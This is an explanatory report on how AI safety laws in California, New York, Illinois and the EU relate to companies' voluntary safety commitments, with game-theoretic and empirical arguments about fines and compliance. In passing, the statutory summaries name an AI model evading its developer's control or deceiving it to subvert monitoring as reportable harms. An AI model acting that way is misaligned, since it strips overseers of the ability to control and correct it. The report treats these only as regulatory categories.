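# Binding AI safety rules and voluntary commitments: what changes in company conduct, liability and public trust

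## What companies promised and what the law now requires

Voluntary commitments and binding safety rules both aim to get the companies that build the most capable AI models to guard against severe harm. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its safety practice without a statute requiring it. A binding obligation is a legal duty, and a public authority can penalise a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have made voluntary commitments since 2023, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written parts of them into law. Most duties under the American state laws are disclosure requirements, which make a company publish or report certain information without necessarily dictating what it does about the risk.

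Whether the move from promises to law does any good depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that law replaces voluntary pledges, so that once a statute covers a subject, companies promise only what it requires. The second is that law changes conduct, so that companies test more, guard their models better or hold back releases they would otherwise have made. The third is that law changes public trust. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a company could cut its promises to the legal minimum and still test as carefully as before, or it could publish every document the law requires without changing how it develops or tests its models.

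Trust here means the belief that a party will do as it should, and trustworthiness means whether it will. A statute could make companies more trustworthy without anyone noticing, or reassure people about companies whose conduct hasn't changed. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in AGORA's public database of AI laws, opens with findings in which legislators predict that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust.

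### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders test new models for dangers before release, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and video so that people could recognise it, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and build systems to help with problems like cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September.

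The companies meant these commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text did not settle which regulation would count or who would decide that this condition had been met.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of state, European and industry rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the number as 20. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, which is a company's written plan for testing its models for severe dangers and responding to any it finds. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. This last promise, a pause pledge, is the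 most demanding one the companies have made.

Some companies already had frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under these frameworks, generally, if tests show that a model has reached a defined level of ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. The company chooses the tests, the levels and the safeguards, and it judges the results. Companies have continued to make pledges alongside the statutes, most recently in the White House Joint Commitment of September 2026.

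### California's SB 53, step by step

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

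It is hard to say exactly how many companies this covers. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS found three models above the threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and concluded that in practice the thresholds applied only to xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because companies seldom publish the size of their training runs and outsiders have to estimate it.

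The duties all depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. The act therefore does not cover the harm done by a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice one at a time, however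 large the total.

A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review it at least once a year.

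The framework must address each heading, but the company decides what to say. The law then requires the company to follow what it wrote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill shortly before passage, that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks".

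Suppose one company promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone develop biological weapons, while a competitor says it will consider outside testing where appropriate. Both then release a model that no outsider has tested. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from the first company but probably has no case against the second. The act also lets the first company withdraw its promise. A large developer may strengthen or weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives a justification for any material change. The act sets no standard for that justification.

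Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must give contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. Under the act, it can meet these requirements with a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model.

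The rules differ for models that a company uses only internally. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The public does not see these summaries.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the definition covers only incidents that have already harmed someone. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, for example, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. On the plain wording, a thief who copied the weights but had not yet used them would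 not trigger that part of the duty. However, a developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not misstate its compliance with its own framework. The law exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest mistake is still a breach if a careful company would not have made it.

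**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Nor may it forbid such reports by contract. The term covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out most of the workforce, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows in court that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

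**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the civil penalty, which depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. It applies to missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the company's own framework. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

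SB 53 is much less demanding than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required a means of shutting a model down completely, safety protocols before training began, annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its penalties ran up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. To meet opposition to SB 53, its sponsors gave up independent audits from 2030, a $10 million maximum penalty, whistleblower protection for contractors and public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Late additions included the good-faith exception. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade associations opposed it or asked for further changes.

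### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version that passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original article with a near copy of SB 53, so summaries of RAISE written before then are out of date.

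The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's wording is only how it "approaches" them. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will run the scheme and can write rules that require further reporting. That power may be the most important difference, because the office can require more without going back to the legislature. However, the amended act has no whistleblower section.

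Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its independent audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

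The audit is a real but limited check. The auditor assesses whether the company complied with the act, which requires the company to follow a framework it wrote itself, so a company with a modest framework can get a clean audit. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Finding a suitable one may be difficult. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

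The European Union's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, meaning those trained with about 10^23 operations or more, to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, and the EU's AI Office can also find it in smaller models. The act requires these providers to mitigate risks, whereas the American statutes require a company to describe its approach to mitigation and then follow it. The European list of harms is also wider and includes violations of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to the environment.

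The act states these four duties in very general terms. The detail is in the Code of Practice, an EU document that providers of general-purpose models may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. The Code's safety chapter calls for outside evaluation of models, unless a model is similar to one already accepted as safe or the provider cannot find adequate experts. It also sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to a person's health, fundamental rights or property. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends on a single definition whose scope is legally unclear.

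Europe also has the strongest body for checking whether companies comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, access models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code.

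| Law | Main duties on the largest developers | Verifier | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report at each release; report incidents within 15 days (24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life); make no false statements; protect whistleblowers | No mandatory outside check. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
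| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours, registration every two years and no whistleblower section | No mandatory outside check. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can write rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours, yearly registration and a yearly audit | An independent auditor whom the developer hires. The state emergency agency and the Attorney General receive reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
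| European Union, AI Act | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | The AI Office, which can demand documents, examine models and commission evaluations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

European penalties can be much larger than California's. A company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, while California's Attorney General would have to prove 300 separate violations to reach the same sum.

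Federal action could also block the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 includes a clause saying it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress has not passed its own law on frontier AI. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, although CSIS notes that the draft's provisions on frontier models followed the same pattern as the state laws.

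### How much of this companies already did

The legislatures acknowledged that their ideas came from industry practice. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made it "an industry best practice" to write, use and publish safety frameworks, and that the problem was inconsistent and insufficient reporting across developers. New York's legislators adopted almost the same sentence.

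CSIS, an outside observer, reached a similar view after comparing nine documents: six state bills, the Code of Practice's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine call for risk assessment, risk mitigation and a safety framework published in some form. The bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while those that would have required much more failed or lost those provisions. Compliance may therefore require little new work from a company that already publishes a framework and regularly issues system cards. Latham & Watkins tells clients who have prepared for the California and New York laws that Illinois's will require "only modest adjustments" until the audit requirement begins.

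There is a decent case for building law this way. In the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A legislature that had fixed a list of tests in 2023 would now be requiring the wrong ones. A company's promises are also worth more when it must either keep them or revise them publicly, rather than being free to drop them quietly. The drawback is that the standard can be no higher than what the companies choose to write, and CSIS itself describes the measures with the widest support as a minimum common denominator.

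Copying also makes the effects of these laws harder to measure. If a company's framework in 2026 closely matches the statute, the company may have adapted to the law, or the law's drafters may have drawn on the company's earlier framework. Influence ran in both directions, often through the same people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on the Code and co-wrote the policy report that California based SB 53 on.

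Some of the legal duties go beyond what companies had promised. No pledge from 2023 or 2024 gave a state attorney general the power to penalise a company for departing from its own framework, and none set a deadline for telling the government about an incident. The Seoul commitments contain no whistleblower protection. The quarterly summaries on internal use are also new, and they cover models that outsiders would otherwise know little about. If the state laws have changed conduct, they have most likely done so in these areas.

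Other promises are not in the statutes. SB 53 has no rule on marking AI-generated media or on research into bias, so even on a generous reading of the White House expiry clause, part of the 2023 list would remain in effect. The bigger omission is the pledge to pause, since none of the three state laws forbids a company to release a model whose risks it cannot control. New York's did before it was amended. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to withhold its Mythos model from general release because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision. This fairly describes the safety statutes but is perhaps too strong as a general statement, since two months later the federal government used export controls to block access to Mythos for people who were not US citizens.

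Anyone deciding whether to trust that a company has kept to its plan will mostly have the company's own account to go on, at least until the first Illinois audits appear. The public can read the frameworks and release reports, but companies write both and may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports go to state officials and are exempt from public-records law in California, New York and Illinois. Each state will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

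## Theory: why a legal duty could strengthen or weaken voluntary effort

Economists and legal scholars have described several ways a legal duty can change what companies do voluntarily, and five of them apply to AI developers. One is a reason to expect more care once a law is in place, and the other four are reasons to expect weaker promises, less effort or both. They can operate together, so the same law could lead a careless company to do more and a careful one to do less.

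### Collective action

Suppose two companies are building similar models, and each chooses whether to be careful, which takes time and money. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are careless, each gets 1. If only one is careless, it reaches the market first and gets 4, while its careful rival gets 0.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
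| **A is careless** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by being careless whether B is careful (4 rather than 3) or careless (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both are careless and get 1 each, although both would prefer to be careful and get 3 each.

Now suppose a law fines careless companies an amount F, and the chance of detection is q, so a careless company expects to lose qF. It then gets 4 − qF if its rival is careful and 1 − qF if its rival is careless, while a careful company still gets 3 and 0 in those cases. Care is the better choice in both cases if qF is greater than 1. If qF is 1.5, for example, both companies choose care, each gets 3, and neither pays a fine. A company could therefore sensibly ask for a law that binds it, provided the law also binds its rivals.

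Anthropic (2025) made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53 that September. It wrote that without the law, competition could give companies a growing incentive to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. In December it added that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. This is a good argument for mandatory disclosure, but it is not enough to justify mandatory care. Although SB 53 stops a company from gaining an edge by publishing nothing, the company can still gain one by publishing a modest plan, following it, and testing less than its rivals.

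The fine also has to be large enough to deter companies, and California's probably isn't. The California Legislature cut the maximum to a tenth of the original figure, so detection would have to be ten times as likely for the fine to deter as much. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers may help, since employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees if they win (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*).

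A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue might gain a week on its rivals by skipping some tests. If that lead is worth 1 percent of a week's revenue, or about $1.9 million, it is worth more than the maximum fine for a single violation, so the company would profit even if it were certain to be caught. A one-in-ten chance of paying the European maximum for a company of that size would cost it $30 million on average. Fines alone are therefore much more likely to make care the better choice in Europe.

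The two-company game is very simple, since the companies choose once and never react to each other. Competition can also weaken care in more detailed models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites 2016 work by Armstrong and colleagues on how the value of arriving first weakens safety incentives, and a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed.

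Companies may sometimes restrain themselves without any law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if this risk is low, but hold back if it is high to avoid losing those profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, and the firms' expectations of each other determine which one occurs. Even a law with small fines might help here by giving each firm a reason to expect restraint from the other, although the paper does not model such a law.

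Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in their model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more from cheating. This supports disclosure requirements in general, but SB 53's summaries on internal models are confidential and don't give rivals the information they would need.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played such a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move gave a larger immediate reward but increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would choose the unsafe move less often when the maximum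 was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their rival had done so or when they had fallen behind.

The result suggests that a law may affect a company's conduct more by changing what it sees its rivals doing than by making an existing penalty somewhat harsher. However, the players were individuals in a stylised game, and the setback was not a legal penalty.

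If the collective-action account is right, the least careful developers should improve most after a law takes effect, and the most careful should remain at least as careful as before. The account also assumes that companies would prefer a world in which everyone is careful, and there is some evidence that they would. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. However, a company can easily make such a statement while waiting for the others to slow down.

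### Pledges as a way to avert law

A company may also make promises in the hope of avoiding a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the theory for environmental regulation. Consumers who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is costly. Companies can therefore prevent a law by voluntarily giving consumers enough of what they want that the rest isn't worth lobbying for.

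Suppose a strict law would be worth 15 to consumers and getting it passed would cost them 10. They will lobby for it. If companies voluntarily provide improvements worth 6, the law would add only 9, so consumers will not lobby. The companies have then avoided the strict law by doing less than half of what it would have required. Economists call this pre-emption, which differs from the legal sense of a federal law overriding a state one.

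Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads companies to release less toxic chemical pollution voluntarily, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of that threat. They found that a greater threat led companies to release less. At least in this case, companies' voluntary effort was real but depended on a credible threat of regulation.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that companies made their 2023 and 2024 pledges partly to persuade legislators that no law was needed. Such pledges should fade once a law has passed, because there is less left to avert, or if the threat of a law goes away, for example if Congress blocks state laws without replacing them. Because the theory predicts a decline in both cases, it is hard to test by looking for a decline alone. A better test is whether companies promise most when a strict bill has a good chance of passing,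 as they should if they pledge in order to avert law.

Passing one law need not end the threat of further legislation, either. Illinois added an audit requirement after SB 53, and a company might keep making promises in the hope of avoiding the next statute. The joint pledge at the White House in September 2026 came after all three states had legislated, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

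Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, models agreements in which a government typically offers modest technical help and good publicity to firms that reach certain goals. In this model, a government may use such agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition has made stronger measures impossible. Earlier work had treated them as a cheap way for companies to head off regulation. The 2023 White House commitments could fit Lyon's explanation, since the administration obtained them when Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. If so, the pledges didn't prevent a law, because there was no serious prospect of one. They should then be judged more favorably, because the alternative was no measure at all rather than a strict statute.

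Companies can have other motives. Innes and Sam (2008), reviewing why firms voluntarily cut pollution, list avoiding future liability, boycotts and frequent inspections. They add that a firm may want to encourage tighter standards that raise its rivals' costs. A company with this motive wants the law to pass and has no reason to abandon its practices afterwards.

This motive is hard to distinguish from Anthropic's stated reason for supporting SB 53. Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices it already followed, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from scratch. But it also asked for developers to give more detail about their tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules, and both would have added to its own burden.

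### The legal minimum becomes the target

Without a law, a company has to decide for itself how much testing is enough, perhaps by asking what its researchers, customers and critics will accept. Once a law exists, its managers can ask their lawyers what it requires and do no more. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists among the advantages of voluntary measures that companies can pursue aims other than minimising legal risk. A binding obligation could take this advantage away.

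A legal minimum does not by itself give a company that already exceeds it a reason to cut back, because extra effort that was worth the cost before should still be worth it. The prediction that a legal duty would weaken voluntary effort therefore depends on a good argument that something else would also change. Customers might come to treat legal compliance as good enough and stop rewarding anything beyond it. Critics might turn their attention to companies that break the law. Inside the company, the legal department might take over decisions that safety researchers used to make.

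If companies that exceed the legal minimum cut back to it, average effort can fall even though every company complies. Imagine four companies whose efforts score 2, 6, 8 and 8, for an average of 6, and a law that requires 4. The average rises to 6.5 if the weakest company improves to 4 and the others don't change, but it falls to 4 if the other three also drop to the minimum.

SB 53 sets a low minimum for companies to drift towards, since each company decides how demanding its own framework is. The statute's text in AGORA's database shows that legislators wanted more than this minimum. The act encourages developers to make release reports that match or exceed industry best practice, but expressly does not require them to. Its findings also state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the risks they can foresee.

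One provision might raise the minimum over time. A framework must describe how the company approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading companies keep improving, they raise what counts as best practice. The minimum could also fall if those companies all relaxed their standards, because the consensus would then be weaker.

A company can try to avoid the drift by keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal documents. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and similar rules and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of best practice, even where it went beyond the law. The separation leaves room for voluntary standards above the legal minimum, but it also lets a company lower those standards without changing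 the document that the law requires it to follow. Anthropic changed its voluntary policy in 2026, though that change could have had several causes.

### When a fine becomes a price

Crowding out occurs when people put less willing effort into an act because someone has attached a penalty or payment to it. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which reports an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent was late.

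The study ran for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres were the control group. At the start of week 17 the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. The average was about 16 while the fine was in force and about 19 in the four weeks after its removal. The control group's average went from 10 to 9 to 8 over the same periods. The fine had roughly doubled late arrivals, and removing it did not bring them back down.

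Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and said they couldn't distinguish between them with their data. The first is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher as generous and tried not to take advantage of her, but once there was a fine, they saw looking after the child as a service with a price and bought as much of it as they liked. The second doesn't require parents' feelings to change. Their contract had never mentioned lateness, so they might have feared that a centre would do something drastic, such as expelling the child. They could infer from the fine that the worst consequence was paying 10 shekels.

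The information explanation applies to companies more easily than the guilt explanation. Before SB 53, a company that broke a safety promise could not be sure how the state would respond. The act now caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. If managers treat that cap as the worst that could happen, the law might make them less cautious. They would be mistaken, because private lawsuits, European fines and federal restrictions are all still possible, and a frontier developer's lawyers would presumably tell them so.

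The size of the fine also matters. In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and promised some of them extra money for each correct answer. Those promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than every other group, including those promised nothing extra. For a parent on the average Israeli salary, the day-care fine was about 0.015 percent of a year's pay. California's maximum fine of $1 million is the same share of revenue for a company that takes in about $6.7 billion a year, and a smaller share for any company that takes in more.

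The analogy between late parents and AI companies has limits. Gneezy and Rustichini thought that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Parents also knew the centre would notice if they were late, whereas an AI company might expect to get away with a breach. Parents have a personal relationship with the teacher, while a company's promises were partly commercial from the start, so there may be less goodwill for a fine to destroy. The people who do a company's safety work may well have moral motives, which could weaken if their job came to consist of satisfying a statute, but the experiment doesn't test this.

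The result may be less robust than its fame suggests. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues asked people in an online survey how they would behave in the day-care situation. In their initial results, a fine reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and there was no sign of the shift in moral attitudes that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. Answers about an imagined case are weaker evidence than what parents did, so the survey doesn't overturn the original study, but it does make it unwise to assume that a fine on an AI company will backfire.

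### Promising less

California can fine a large developer for violating the developer's own safety framework, so the company's lawyers have a reason to recommend a framework that is hard to violate.

A simple model shows how this works. Let p be the strength of a company's promise. A stronger promise brings benefits, such as a better reputation with customers and staff, worth rp. It also carries a risk, because an ambitious promise is both more likely to be broken and likely to be broken by more. Let this cost grow with the square of p, and let it consist of the damage to the company's reputation, R, and the expected fine, qF. The company then chooses p to maximise

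rp − (R + qF)p²

The best choice is where the benefit of promising slightly more just equals the extra risk, so that r = 2(R + qF)p. This gives

p = r / (2(R + qF))

Suppose r = 1 and R = 0.5. With no law, qF is 0 and the best p is 1. If a law adds an expected fine of 0.5, the best p falls to 0.5. The company promises half as much because promising now carries more risk for the same benefit.

The effect disappears if the law sets a minimum for what a plan must contain. If every plan must have a strength of at least 1, the company can't escape the fine by promising 0.5. The best it can do is promise exactly 1, as it did before the law. But its net benefit from promising falls from 0.5 without the law to 0 with it, so companies would probably lobby hard against such a minimum. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and don't show how large the effect is for any real company.

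The model also leaves out two things that could reverse its conclusion. First, a legally enforceable promise may be worth more because people have more reason to believe it. If r rose from 1 to 2 in the example, the company would promise 1 again despite the fine, so the result depends heavily on whether onlookers find regulated promises more credible. Second, the model covers what a company promises but not how much care it takes. A company that keeps a modest promise may be safer than one that breaks an ambitious one. Weaker wording is a bad sign only if the company's behaviour follows the wording, or if outsiders needed the stronger promise to hold the company to account.

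A company's incentive to promise less also depends on how easily it can revise its promises later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises developers' voluntary commitments because the companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and revise the commitments unilaterally. SB 53 still lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it does so publicly. Because the company can withdraw a strong promise before breaching it, it has less reason to promise little at the outset, but the promise is also less useful to everyone else.

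The rule against false statements may create a similar pressure. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The author replied that the act probably forces companies to make fairly detailed statements about it anyway, so penalising false statements made in bad faith does more good than harm. The reader answered that companies don't have to discuss the risk in podcasts and blog posts, where silence remains the safest choice. Both points seem right. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce the problem, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer that executives say nothing.

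*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed that each company write its own rules and that the government ratify them before enforcing them. Letting officials reject weak plans would serve much the same purpose as requiring minimum content. Under SB 53, companies also write their own rules and the government enforces them, but no one has to approve the plans.

Developers may still make safety promises when broken promises are punished. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers may agree in advance to act safely, and only those who break an agreement they made are punished. These optional agreements lead to more safe behaviour than punishment alone when unsafe development is attractive to each developer but leaves everyone worse off. If skipping precautions makes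 a developer 1.5 times as fast, that conflict arises when the risk of losing everything through a disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is lower and taking it benefits society, developers can decline to commit and carry on without punishment.

Two features of the model explain why developers didn't refuse to commit. Those willing to commit acted safely only if the other side committed too, so a developer that refused would face an unsafe rival. The agreement's terms were also fixed, so no developer could sign a weaker version. Under SB 53, however, a company chooses the wording of its own framework, and writing a vague one doesn't lead its competitors to act less safely.

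### How to tell the mechanisms apart

If safety frameworks became weaker after a law took effect, several of these accounts could explain it, so the weakening alone would do little to show which is right. It would help more to know which companies changed their promises, when they did so, and whether their conduct changed too.

| Mechanism | What companies would promise | What companies would do | What would count against it |
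|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Careful companies keep their promises as strong as before, and others move closer to them | The least careful companies improve most, especially where detection is likely and fines are large | Careless companies publish the required documents but test no more than before |
| Pre-emption | Pledges grow when a strict law is likely, then fade once it passes or the threat recedes | Effort rises and falls with the threat | Pledges and effort stay the same after the threat has gone |
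| The legal minimum becomes the target | Frameworks come to resemble one another and say little beyond what the statute requires | Careless companies improve to the minimum, while careful ones cut back towards it | Companies that exceeded the minimum continue to do so |
| Crowding out | Companies treat keeping a promise as a cost to weigh against the fine | Breaches become more common after a small fine begins, and stay common if it ends | Breaches become less common as soon as the fine begins |
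| Promising less | Companies use vaguer wording in plans they can be fined for breaking, unless the law fixes a minimum content | Conduct may not change at all | Promises stay specific and demanding even though companies can be fined for breaking them |

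## Studies of other industries that moved from voluntary to mandatory rules

SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, too short to tell the five mechanisms apart, but other industries offer longer records. American chemical makers wrote their own safety code with no penalties, India told its larger companies how much to spend on good causes, and the European Union made a voluntary code on disinformation part of a statute. In each case, researchers could compare companies or years using measures such as pounds of toxic emissions or rupees spent.

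### A voluntary code without penalties

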